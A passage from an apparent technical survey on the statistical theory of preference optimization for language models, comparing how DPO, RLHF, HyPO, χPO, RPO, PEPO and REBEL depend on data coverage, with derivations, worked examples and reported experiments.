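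The result shows that such a policy exists among those with a small error, but not that training would find it. In a simulation in the same paper, with 500 unrelated responses and data on only half of them, DPO training raised the average probability of the unseen half, which gives some support for the mechanism.

### When the reference probability is tiny but positive

Other papers forbid this construction. Huang and colleagues assume that π_ref gives every response positive probability, and they treat the DPO loss as infinite for any policy that violates its support. Liu and colleagues assume full support and finite log ratios. These conventions suit language models, whose softmax output layer gives every token some probability. (Truncated sampling, which discards unlikely tokens during generation, can still put real zeros into the data distribution.)

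Suppose the third response has a reference probability of one in a million. The penalty is no longer infinite, because the KL divergence can be at most log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With β = 0.1, the penalty is at most 1.4.

The loss can still be large. Suppose the first two responses have reward 1 and equal reference probabilities, the third has reward 0, and a policy gives the third a probability of 39%. The third response's implicit reward is then about 1.3 higher than the others', although its true reward is 1 lower. This error of 2.3 affects only two pairs in a million, so ε_stat is 0.0033. But the policy's expected reward is 0.39 lower than the reference policy's, and its KL penalty is 0.47 higher.

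The number of pairs now matters. A dataset of 100,000 pairs has about an 18% chance of containing the third response. If the response is absent, the loss is exactly as uninformative as in the original counterexample. In ten million pairs, the response appears about 20 times and usually loses, so a policy that favors it fits the data poorly. No number of pairs could remove the failure in the original counterexample, but here it takes on the order of a million. The all-policy coverage coefficient is also a million here, attained by a policy that always gives the third response.

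Huang and colleagues give an example with only two candidate reward functions, both between 0 and 1, one of which is the true reward. It therefore avoids the objection that an arbitrary policy from an unrestricted class proves little. The reference probabilities depend on n, the number of pairs. The table shows the case n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, when the fit returns the wrong candidate.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | Learned probability |
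|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Common and bad | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |

About 13.5% of datasets contain neither rare response. The two candidates then fit equally well, and DPO may return the policy for the wrong one. That policy has an expected reward of 0.02, whereas always giving the baseline response has an expected reward of 0.5 and a coverage coefficient of 2.

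Here ε_stat is 0.045. The comparison policy contributes 0.06 to the bound, and the learned policy, whose coefficient is about 1,800, contributes 1.9. The actual shortfall in J_β is 0.80, so the bound is too high by a factor of about 2.5, but it correctly attributes most of the shortfall to the learned policy. Every response in the data also loses probability, much as both preferred and dispreferred summaries did in Agarwal and colleagues' logistic runs.

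A larger β would help in this instance, since the shortfall in expected reward is only 0.04 at β = 0.2. But Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a large β increases the shortfall, and show that for any β above 1/(2 log n) the shortfall can still be of order 1/log n, which only halves when n grows from a thousand pairs to a million. Replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty restores a rate of 1/√n on the same problem.

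Song and colleagues also give an example for the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π̂) in which the response with the wrong implicit reward has positive reference probability. That probability is 1/m⁴, the implicit reward is too high by m, and all other implicit rewards are correct. As m grows, the mean squared error, 1/m², vanishes, but the forward divergence grows roughly as m/β. The divergence in the training objective, KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref), grows only as 4 log m. The example requires unbounded implicit rewards, so a fixed V_max rules it out.

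### RLHF and local coverage

Song and colleagues contrast DPO with two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to the same preference pairs and then optimizes the KL-penalized objective on fresh responses from the policy. They call this method online, although the fresh responses need no new human labels. Sampling matters because KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages log ratios over responses from π, while DPO evaluates them only on the responses in its dataset.

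If the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, the resulting policy has a KL divergence from π_ref of at most 2R′/β. The reference policy has zero divergence and a fitted reward of at least −R′, and no policy has a fitted reward above R′, so a policy with a larger divergence would have a lower objective than the reference policy. The proof therefore requires coverage only for policies within this divergence of π_ref, a condition that Song and colleagues call local coverage. These policies assign zero probability to any response that has zero probability under π_ref, so the three-response failure cannot occur.

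Local coverage can still be a demanding condition. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the allowed divergence is 20. If a policy with that divergence always gives the same response, its probability ratio for that response is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence allows exponentially large ratios, and they conjecture that coverage of the optimal policy alone would not be enough for RLHF.

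The separation also depends on bounding the reward model but not DPO's implicit reward. If implicit reward differences never exceed V_max, every probability ratio is at most exp(V_max/β), and the divergence of the DPO policy is at most V_max/β. With V_max = 2R′, this limit is the same as RLHF's. Song and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize reward-model outputs and that policy classes have no natural equivalent.

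In the four-response example all rewards are already bounded, and online KL control makes no difference. RLHF with the wrong fitted reward has exactly the same optimum as DPO and puts 96% of its probability on the bad response. Sampling from the policy enforces the KL penalty correctly, but it adds no information about which rare response is good. (The two methods can also differ when the policy class lacks the optimal policy, which is a separate issue.)

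### HyPO

Song and colleagues turned their analysis into an algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, the trainer

- computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs;
- samples responses from the current policy, without labeling them;
- uses these samples to estimate the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref);
- updates the weights to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times the divergence.

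A version with a hard limit of 2R′/β on the divergence has the same local-coverage guarantee as RLHF. In practice R′ is unknown, so λ is a tuning parameter, set to 0.0001 in the summarization runs.

The experiments date from 2024. The first used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained for one epoch on TL;DR summarization, with three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge. The second used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its last four layers trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chat responses, and tested the model on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

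| Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization win rate, 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| KL from reference, 1.4B | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summarization win rate, 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| KL from reference, 2.8B | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The reduction in divergence is clear for both summarization models, but the evidence on quality is weaker. At 1.4B, the standard deviation across seeds was about 2.5 points for each method, so the four-point gain is not very secure. The gain at 2.8B is more convincing. On MT-Bench, HyPO only avoided the damage that DPO did, since the untrained Llama model already scored 8.10. The chat version of HyPO also penalized response length, which makes it harder to attribute its results to the KL term alone.

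HyPO takes longer to train, at four to five hours instead of one to two for summarization and 18 hours instead of three for chat. Its reported summarization win rate also stayed below that of PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm. The HyPO paper suggests that a separate reward model may generalize better.

The measured divergences also give a lower bound on coverage. An average of ratios is at least the exponential of their average logarithm, so C^π is at least exp(KL(π ‖ π_ref)). For the 2.8B model, the coefficient is therefore at least about 10³⁰ for DPO and 10²¹ for HyPO. HyPO kept the policy closer to π_ref, in line with the theory, but the centered bound is vacuous for both models at any ε_stat a preference dataset could achieve.

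### Coverage of features

Coefficients this large arise from treating each response as unrelated to every other. If rewards depend on shared features, comparisons between some responses give information about others. The coverage analysis of preference learning began in this setting, with *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). In its linear model, the reward is θ⋆ · φ(x,a), where the features φ could be the output of a language model with its last layer removed.

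Let Σ be the average outer product of the feature differences in the training pairs. Let u be the average feature vector of a policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector v. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

|(θ̂ − θ⋆) · u| ≤ √((θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ⋆)) · √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u).

The first factor is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the training pairs, so it corresponds to ε_stat. The second factor replaces √C^π and is large when the policy's responses differ from the reference vector in directions along which the training pairs seldom vary.

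The vector v serves the same purpose as centering on a reference response. Suppose two responses have features (1,1) and (1,0). Comparing them gives information only about the second coordinate, so the coverage factor for the first response is unbounded with v = 0 but at most 1 with v = (1,0). Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

Feature coverage can be good even where probability ratios are infinite. Song and colleagues use three responses with features (1,0), (½,½) and (0,1), and data that compare only the first two. With reward weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The printed proof reverses the weights, which would make the first response the best.) The step from the second response to the third is the same feature change as the step from the first to the second, so its effect on reward can be estimated from the data. With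 enough data, DPO correctly raises the probability of the third response, even though that response never appears in the data. The same extrapolation would favor a bad response if the features were misleading.

But linear structure doesn't remove the problem with the learned policy. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which picking the response with the highest fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. On the same example, a pessimistic method, which ranks policies by the lowest value consistent with the data, has a shortfall of order 1/√n. Its general bound involves the coverage of only the comparison policy, and they prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor over problems with a given level of coverage.

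Later papers cite this work as showing that DPO depends on all-policy coverage. It appeared months before DPO, and its negative result concerns a greedy policy with no KL penalty. Applying that result to DPO relies on DPO also treating its fitted reward as exact.

### The all-policy result in 2026

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) keep the result in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, but are more careful about which distribution has to provide the coverage. They define both coefficients relative to π_data, the distribution that generated the responses. The all-policy coefficient then in effect requires every possible response to have positive probability in the data, including responses that a good policy would never give. With responses of up to 53 tokens, as in Song and colleagues' summarization runs, and a vocabulary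 of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses.

The distinction between π_data and π_ref matters for UltraFeedback because its responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Coverage by the model in training is therefore the wrong quantity, including in HyPO's chat experiment. Nobody outside the companies that run the proprietary models can compute the probabilities those models assigned to the responses.

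Barla and colleagues trained DPO on UltraFeedback for several epochs from several base models. Win rates against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then fell substantially, and the checkpoint with the best validation loss was not the best model. One would expect this pattern if the learned policy drifts out of coverage, though they did not measure the all-policy coefficient. Their method combines several DPO-style models pessimistically and needs only single-policy coverage. The proof covers finite sets of prompts and responses, and the required number of pairs grows with the square of the number of possible responses.

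No method can avoid a dependence on single-policy coverage when the dataset is fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting policy. On its worst-case problems, the expected divergence KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂) is at least of order C/n once n is large, where C measures how well policies within a given distance of π⋆ cover its features. C can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio, but on these problems it still grows exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and π⋆.

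## Choosing a regularizer that needs less coverage

Every method that learns from a fixed dataset depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. DPO also depends on how well they cover the learned policy, because it treats its implicit reward as exact even for responses about which the data contain almost no information. A pessimistic method avoids this second dependence by subtracting a penalty from each policy's estimated value, with a larger penalty when the data leave that value more uncertain.

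Let V̂(π) be the estimated value of a policy, V(π) its true value, and Γ(π) a bound on the difference between them. If π̂ maximizes V̂ − Γ, then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − Γ(π̂) ≥ V̂(π†) − Γ(π†) ≥ V(π†) − 2Γ(π†).

The outer inequalities use the error bound, and the middle one holds because π̂ has the highest penalized value. The shortfall is at most 2Γ(π†), which doesn't involve the uncertainty about π̂. Finding a Γ that a trainer can use with a language model is difficult, and Huang and colleagues call this perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism in practice.

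### Why the χ² divergence fits

The change of measure in the previous section bounds the error in a policy's value, relative to the reference policy, by √C^π · ε_stat. The penalty should therefore grow with C^π. The χ² divergence does this exactly:

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[ (π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) − 1)² ] = ½ (C^π − 1).

The second equality comes from expanding the square. Under π_ref the mean ratio is 1 and the mean squared ratio is C^π.

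The KL divergence grows much more slowly, since it is at most log C^π. For a policy with a coverage coefficient of 1,000 and ε_stat = 0.05, the possible error is 1.58. With β = 0.016, the χ² penalty is about 8 and the KL penalty is at most 0.11. A larger β would raise the KL penalty, but it would also limit improvements that the data support.

Now suppose the trainer maximizes E_π[r̂] − β · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) for a fitted reward r̂. With J as plain expected reward, the change of measure gives

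J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ √C^π† · ε_stat + (β/2) · C^π† + [ √C^π̂ · ε_stat − (β/2) · C^π̂ ].

Everything about the learned policy is inside the brackets. Its error grows with the square root of its coverage coefficient, while the penalty grows linearly, so the bracket can never exceed ε_stat²/(2β). This leaves

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ √C^π† · ε_stat + β · C^π†/2 + ε_stat²/(2β).

A large β penalizes the comparison policy too heavily, and a small one allows overoptimization. The best choice is β = ε_stat/√C^π†. With ε_stat = 0.05 and C^π† = 10, the bound is as follows.

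| β | √C^π† · ε_stat | β · C^π†/2 | ε_stat²/(2β) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.016 (best) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Without the penalty, the bound would be 1.74 for a learned policy with a coefficient of 1,000. A bound of 0.32 is still weak if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but using four times as much data and retuning β would halve it, regardless of which policy training produces.

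### From DPO to χPO

One way to apply the penalty is to fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. Like DPO, χPO needs only a single supervised fit. Its derivation follows DPO's but uses a different divergence.

1. Write the penalty as β · E_ref[f(π/π_ref)] for a convex function f. If the optimal policy gives every response positive probability, setting derivatives to zero yields

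   r⋆(x,a) = β · f′(π⋆(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + a constant for the prompt.

   For the KL divergence, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which leads back to DPO.

2. For the χ² divergence, f′(z) = z − 1, so the implicit reward would be β times the plain probability ratio. But the χ² penalty can push probabilities all the way to zero, and then the formula fails.

3. Add the KL divergence to the χ² divergence. The derivative becomes f′(z) = z + log z. The logarithm falls without limit as z approaches zero, so a small positive probability can represent any reward, however low.

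4. Substitute the new formula into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, where the constants cancel.

The toy case from the first section, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, shows why the log term is necessary. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the pure χ² penalty always picks the rare response. The ratios of its probabilities to the reference probabilities are 0 and 10, so the implicit reward difference is 0.5, although the true difference is 1. This policy would therefore mispredict the annotators' choices, and minimizing the loss would move training away from it. With the log term, the common response keeps a probability of about 0.04%, which makes the implicit difference exactly 1.

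The resulting loss is

L(π) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( clip[ β · φ(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − β · φ(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)) ] ), with φ(z) = z + log z.

The clip at ±2R_max is the one described earlier. Training doesn't require computing a χ² divergence, because the learned policy automatically maximizes expected implicit reward minus β times both the KL and χ² divergences, just as a DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty.

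The added KL term raises the bound only slightly, by at most β · log C^π†, or 0.04 in the tuned example. Huang and colleagues also show that any positive weight γ ≤ 1 on the logarithm gives the same guarantee up to constants.

χPO's optimal policy can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most 1 + R_max/β, whereas DPO's limit is exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 5 and β = 0.05, χPO's limit is 101. For a 50-token summary, this allows each token to become about 10% more likely on average. DPO's limit allows each token to become more than seven times as likely.

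### The guarantee and the choice of β

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues makes two assumptions. The policy class must contain the optimal policy for the mixed penalty (not the KL-only optimum that DPO requires), and implicit reward differences must stay within ±V_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every comparison policy at once, up to constants:

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( C^π† · log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + β · C^π† + β⁻¹ · V_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

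This is the three-term bound above with the likelihood bound replacing ε_stat. Choosing the best β for a given comparison policy makes the whole bound the same order as its square-root term, so the required number of pairs grows with C^π†/ε².

The constants are again too loose for planning. The tuned bound has a factor of 68, given in an appendix. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C^π† = 10, log(|Π|/δ) = 20 and 20,000 pairs, the bound on the shortfall is about 100 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

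The assumption on V_max caps every probability ratio at about V_max/β. This is a kind of all-policy coverage, so the assumption may look circular. Huang and colleagues reply that the optimal χPO policy satisfies such a cap anyway, so nothing is lost by excluding policies that violate it. For DPO, any cap far below exp(R_max/β) could exclude the optimal policy. The penalty argument also gives a tighter bound than the cap alone. In the tuned example with V_max = 2, it limits the learned policy's error to 0.08 rather than 0.56.

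The trainer can't calculate the best β from the preference data, because the best β depends on the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, and choosing the most useful comparison policy requires knowing every candidate's true value. Held-out preference pairs don't help much, because they measure errors on the reference policy's responses, while β controls the damage from errors on other responses. New judgments of the trained policy's responses would help, but collecting them means the dataset is no longer fixed.

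When the coverage coefficient is unknown, Huang and colleagues suggest setting β in proportion to the bound on ε_stat. The guarantee then grows with C^π† instead of its square root. The row with β = 0.05 in the table above uses this setting, and there the loss from not knowing the coefficient is modest. With a coefficient of 100, however, the guarantee would be 3.0 instead of 1.0. This setting still requires values for R_max and |Π|, which are hard to obtain.

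Single-policy coverage is also enough only when preferences come from a reward. For general preferences, which can be cyclic, Huang and colleagues construct two problems where a best policy has probability ratios of at most 2. Any method that learns from a fixed dataset has an expected error of at least 1/8 on at least one of them, however many preference pairs the dataset contains.

### A problem that defeats every β for DPO

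In the four-response example from the previous section, DPO with the wrong fitted reward put 96% of its probability on the rare bad response. With the same fitted reward and the same β = 0.05, χPO puts about 0.5% on that response and more than 99% on the baseline. Its expected reward is 0.497, compared with 0.02 for DPO. χPO can multiply the bad response's reference probability of 0.0005 by at most 21.

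A larger β would also protect DPO here, which is why Huang and colleagues add the second prompt mentioned earlier. This prompt is as common as the first. Its baseline has a small reward of ζ = log 2/(2 log n), its other responses have zero reward, and the fitted reward is correct. There are then two cases.

- If β is below 1/(2 log n), DPO favors the bad rare response on the original prompt. The overall shortfall is at least 1/16, whatever the value of n.
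- If β is above 1/(2 log n), DPO stays too close to the reference policy on the added prompt. It gives the baseline a probability of at most two thirds, which makes the overall shortfall at least ζ/6, a quantity of order 1/log n.

χPO with β proportional to 1/√n has a shortfall of order 1/√n on the same problem. When the fit returns the wrong reward, a direct calculation gives these shortfalls at the best β for each method:

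| Number of pairs n | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |

The result concerns the worst case at each dataset size n, using a problem whose rare responses become rarer as n grows. On any fixed problem of this kind, enough data would eventually reveal which rare response is good. The result also assumes that ties between the two candidate rewards are broken in favor of the wrong one, but breaking them by coin flip would only halve the probability of failure.

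### A small test on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR summarization, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries of 512 posts against summaries from the dataset. The table gives mean win rates and standard errors over three seeds.

| Epochs | χPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.005 | DPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
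| 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At β = 0.05 and one epoch, which the authors treat as the standard setting for DPO, DPO and χPO are indistinguishable. Both also perform best at this setting, so the experiment gives no evidence that χPO produces a better model when the trainer tunes each method. It does support the claim that χPO tolerates long training and weak regularization much better than DPO does. χPO can still overoptimize, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by more than eight points between one epoch and four.

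Comparing the methods at equal β also favors χPO when β is small, because the same β imposes a much stronger penalty in χPO. Comparing them at equal KL divergence from the reference policy would separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

The implementation also departs from the theory. Probability ratios of whole responses made training unstable, so the implementation replaced z + log z with a clipped version of z^α + γ log z, with α and γ tuned separately for each setting. DPO had no comparable extra parameters. The paper's text describes a search over α = ¼ and 1, but its table of settings lists 1.25 and 2, which would make the penalty stronger than χ². The experiment used one small model, one task and one judge, so I think the result shows that the mechanism can work but gives little evidence of how much it would help a large model.

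### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A simpler modification adds a supervised fine-tuning loss, which raises the probability of the chosen responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive this loss from pessimism in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* and call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

The derivation starts from a game against an adversary. For each policy, the adversary picks a reward model that fits the preference data well but gives that policy a low value compared with a baseline policy. The trainer then chooses the policy with the best worst case. A policy that favors responses absent from the data has a poor worst case, because the adversary can assign those responses low rewards without worsening the fit.

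This max-min problem is impractical for a language model, so the derivation swaps the order. The reward model comes first, and the policy then maximizes the KL-penalized objective for it. That maximization has the closed form from DPO's derivation, and substituting it gives the loss

L_RPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + η · β · E over a from π_base of [ −log π(a|x) ],

where η sets the strength of the adversary. In their experiments, the baseline policy π_base is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset.

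In the earlier three-response counterexample, the DPO loss did not depend on the probability of a response absent from the data. The supervised term addresses this weakness because moving that probability to a preferred response lowers the supervised loss.

The guarantee for the max-min problem has order

(1 + e^(R_max))² · (K² + 1) · √(log(N/δ)) / √n,

plus a term KL(π† ‖ π_ref)/√n. N measures the complexity of the reward class. K is the largest possible ratio between a reward model's average error on comparisons of π† with the baseline and its root-mean-square error on the training pairs. If the training responses and the baseline both come from π_ref, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives K² ≤ C^π†. The bound then grows linearly with the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, like χPO's fallback, and doesn't involve the learned policy's coverage.

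To carry this guarantee over to the practical loss, Liu and colleagues must show that swapping the order changes nothing. They assume that the reward class is compact and satisfies a condition close to convexity. For any two reward models in the class and any weighted average of their objective values, the class must contain a third model whose objective value is no higher than that average for every policy. A convex class, such as linear reward models with a convex set of parameters, satisfies this because it contains every weighted average of its members. However, the average of two neural networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network of the same size.

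Huang and colleagues use the two-prompt problem above to argue that the guarantee fails without convexity. The problem's reward class contains only two candidates, which have the same DPO loss when neither rare response appears in the data. With the reference policy as the baseline, they also have the same supervised loss by symmetry, so no weight on the supervised term can separate them. DPO with the supervised loss can therefore return the same bad policy as plain DPO. The original max-min method avoids that policy because the adversary can choose the other candidate whenever a policy favors one rare response.

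A convex class would solve the problem because it would also contain the average of the two candidates. On the original prompt, this average gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, the same as the baseline, so there is no reason to favor either. The example therefore proves that the max-min guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the practical loss. Its relevance to large networks is less clear, since a flexible network may approximate such averages even if its class isn't convex. Liu and colleagues report that RPO beat DPO with two Zephyr chat models on held-out preference data, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

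### An ensemble for unknown data distributions

Both χPO and RPO require some knowledge of the distribution that produced the responses. χPO assumes that the responses came from the reference policy, and RPO needs a baseline policy that the data cover well. Neither assumption is safe for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many different models. PEPO (Barla et al.) instead estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models.

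Training and generation work as follows.

1. Split the preference data into L disjoint parts.
2. Train a separate low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights on a shared model) on each part, with a slightly pessimistic DPO loss.
3. Score each response by the lowest implicit reward that any adapter gives it, after correcting for each adapter's unknown constant for the prompt.
4. Generate from the policy that is optimal for this lowest reward. Its probabilities are proportional to the smallest of the adapters' corrected probabilities.

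The pessimistic loss in step 2 shifts the sigmoid by an amount that depends on how often a comparison appears. In the theory, this shift has the same effect as adding two lost comparisons to a response's record. A response that won 8 of 10 comparisons gets an estimated reward gap of 0.69 instead of 1.39, while one that won 80 of 100 gets 1.29. If rewards are measured relative to an average response in the data, then with enough adapters, the lowest estimate is very likely to be below the true reward for every response at once.

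The guarantee applies to finite sets of prompts and responses with a separate parameter for each combination. Up to logarithmic factors and powers of R_max, the suboptimality in J_β is at most

√( C⋆ · e^(R_max) · |X| · |A|² / n ),

where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses and C⋆ is the comparison policy's coverage by the true data distribution. PEPO doesn't need to know C⋆ or that distribution. For the same finite setting, χPO's bound has |A| in place of |A|² but a larger exponential factor, and without knowledge of C⋆ it grows faster with coverage. Ignoring powers of R_max, PEPO's bound beats χPO's fallback only if there are fewer than about C⋆ · e^(3R_max) possible responses. For C⋆ = 10 and R_max = 2, this is roughly 4,000.

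The theory also requires L to be at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|²/δ). For the 10²⁴⁹ possible summaries from the previous section, that means about 4,000 adapters, even for a single prompt. The experiments needed only two or three. Larger ensembles did worse with two of the base models, probably because each adapter had less data.

Exact generation uses rejection sampling. One adapter proposes a complete response, and the sampler is less likely to accept it when the other adapters assign it lower probability. This can take many attempts when the adapters disagree, so the main experiments instead apply the minimum to each next-token distribution, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

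On UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rates rose and then stabilized, without the later fall that DPO showed. At each method's best epoch, the AlpacaEval 2 win rates against the starting model were:

| Base model | PEPO | χPO | DPO + supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

These gaps are larger than the noise. But PEPO runs several adapters for every token it generates, and combining models often improves quality for reasons unrelated to pessimism. In a synthetic problem, Barla and colleagues found that PEPO's advantage narrows when the reference policy generates the data, which fits pessimism better than a general benefit from combining models. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure instead of a single trained model, so it suits the last stage of training but not an intermediate one. Finding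 a DPO-like method that needs only single-policy coverage for general policy classes and an unknown data distribution remains an open problem.

### Reducing the error with ratings

Another way to shrink √C · ε_stat is to reduce ε_stat and leave coverage alone. Viano and colleagues do this with rating gaps. Their ML-RDPO, described earlier, adds a squared error for the ratings to the DPO loss. A second method, RDPO, puts the rating gap inside the sigmoid:

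L_RDPO(π) = −Σ log σ( implicit reward difference − (β/β₁) · rating gap ).

The derivation adds the rating, multiplied by β/β₁, to the unknown reward in the KL-penalized objective. A smaller β₁ therefore gives the ratings more weight. The two methods make different assumptions about rating errors.

RDPO makes no statistical assumption about them. Let Err be the mean squared error of the rating gaps on pairs from the data distribution, and let Err_DPO be the usual bound on ε_stat², of order R_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ)/n. With the right β₁, RDPO's suboptimality has order

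√( C_max · min(Err_DPO, Err) ),

where C_max is the all-policy coverage coefficient. The ratings improve the bound only if they are more accurate than what the preferences alone guarantee. Err doesn't shrink as n grows, so with enough preference data the ratings stop helping. The right β₁ is β · Err/Err_DPO, and a trainer knows neither error. The choice of β₁ also changes the objective in the theorem, whose KL weight is ββ₁/(β + β₁). If β and β₁ are both 0.1, for example, the guarantee is for a KL weight of 0.05.

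ML-RDPO assumes that rating gaps equal the true reward gaps plus Gaussian noise with variance v, independent of the annotators' choices. More ratings then average out the noise, and the suboptimality has order

√( C_max · min(R_max² · e^(R_max), R_max² + v) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

With R_max = 5 and v = 1, the minimum is 26 instead of about 3,700, which cuts the required number of pairs by a factor of more than 140. The independence assumption is doubtful for the binarized UltraFeedback data in the experiments, because its preference labels and rating gaps come from the same GPT-4 scores.

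Both bounds still depend on all-policy coverage. By adding a χ² term, as in χPO, Viano and colleagues prove versions that need only single-policy coverage. For RDPO, they again assume that the reference policy generated the data. They found that the χ² term could make RDPO numerically unstable in practice.

In the main experiments, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge compared the trained models with GPT-4 on two chat benchmarks. RDPO had the best win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark and came second or third in the others. When the scores of the preferred and dispreferred responses were deliberately swapped in up to 30% of pairs, the 8B Llama model's performance fell quickly with more swaps at β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10. When only half of the pairs had ratings, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on the Mistral model.

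## Adding up the errors of successive training rounds

The methods so far make a single fit to a fixed set of responses. A trainer who can score new responses can instead generate some from the current policy, score them, update the policy and repeat. Each round of this process has its own squared error in reward differences, and a guarantee for the whole run depends on how these errors combine.

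The simplest case is the algorithm from *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024). It assumes that the trainer can get the reward of any response, usually from a reward model, so there is no sigmoid to invert.

### REBEL's squared loss

In round t, the trainer draws a prompt x, a response a from the current policy π_t, and a response b from a base distribution μ. This can be a fixed dataset or π_t itself. The next policy, π_{t+1}, minimizes the sum over these pairs of

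( (1/η) · [ log(π(a|x)/π_t(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π_t(b|x)) ] − [ r(x,a) − r(x,b) ] )².

This is the regression on reward gaps from Distilled DPO, except that the responses are newly sampled and the latest policy is the reference. The step size η replaces 1/β, so a small η keeps each update close to the previous policy.

Suppose the fit has zero error for every pair of responses. Then (1/η) · log(π_{t+1}/π_t) equals the reward plus a constant for each prompt, and taking exponentials gives

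π_{t+1}(a|x) = π_t(a|x) · exp(η · r(x,a)) / Z_t(x).

This is exact mirror descent, an optimization method in which each step maximizes reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the previous policy. After T rounds, the policy is proportional to π_0 · exp(Tη · r), which maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of weight 1/(Tη) for leaving the starting policy π_0. Its expected reward is therefore at most KL(π† ‖ π_0)/(Tη) below that of any comparison policy π†. In the toy case with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of the rare, better response rises to 0.15 after one round and 0.94 after ten when η = 0.5.

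No regression on a finite sample is exact for every possible pair of texts, so Gao and colleagues assume only that, in every round, the mean of the squared expression above over fresh pairs from π_t and μ is at most ε. Their ε is a squared error, so it corresponds to ε_stat², not ε_stat. If rewards and log ratios are both linear in d features, ε typically falls as d/n, where n is the number of pairs in the round.

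### The proof

Let f_t = (1/η) · log(π_{t+1}/π_t) be the reward that round t fits, and let e_t = f_t − r be the error in f_t. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of π_t's responses. A_t is the true advantage, and Â_t is the advantage computed from f_t. J is the plain expected reward.

1. Start with the mirror-descent inequality. Constants for each prompt disappear in the normalization, so π_{t+1} = π_t · exp(η · Â_t)/Z_t. Taking logarithms and averaging over π† gives

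   η · E_π†[Â_t] = KL(π† ‖ π_t) − KL(π† ‖ π_{t+1}) + log Z_t.

The average of Â_t under π_t is zero. If |Â_t| never exceeds B and ηB ≤ 1, the inequality e^u ≤ 1 + u + u² gives log Z_t ≤ η²B².

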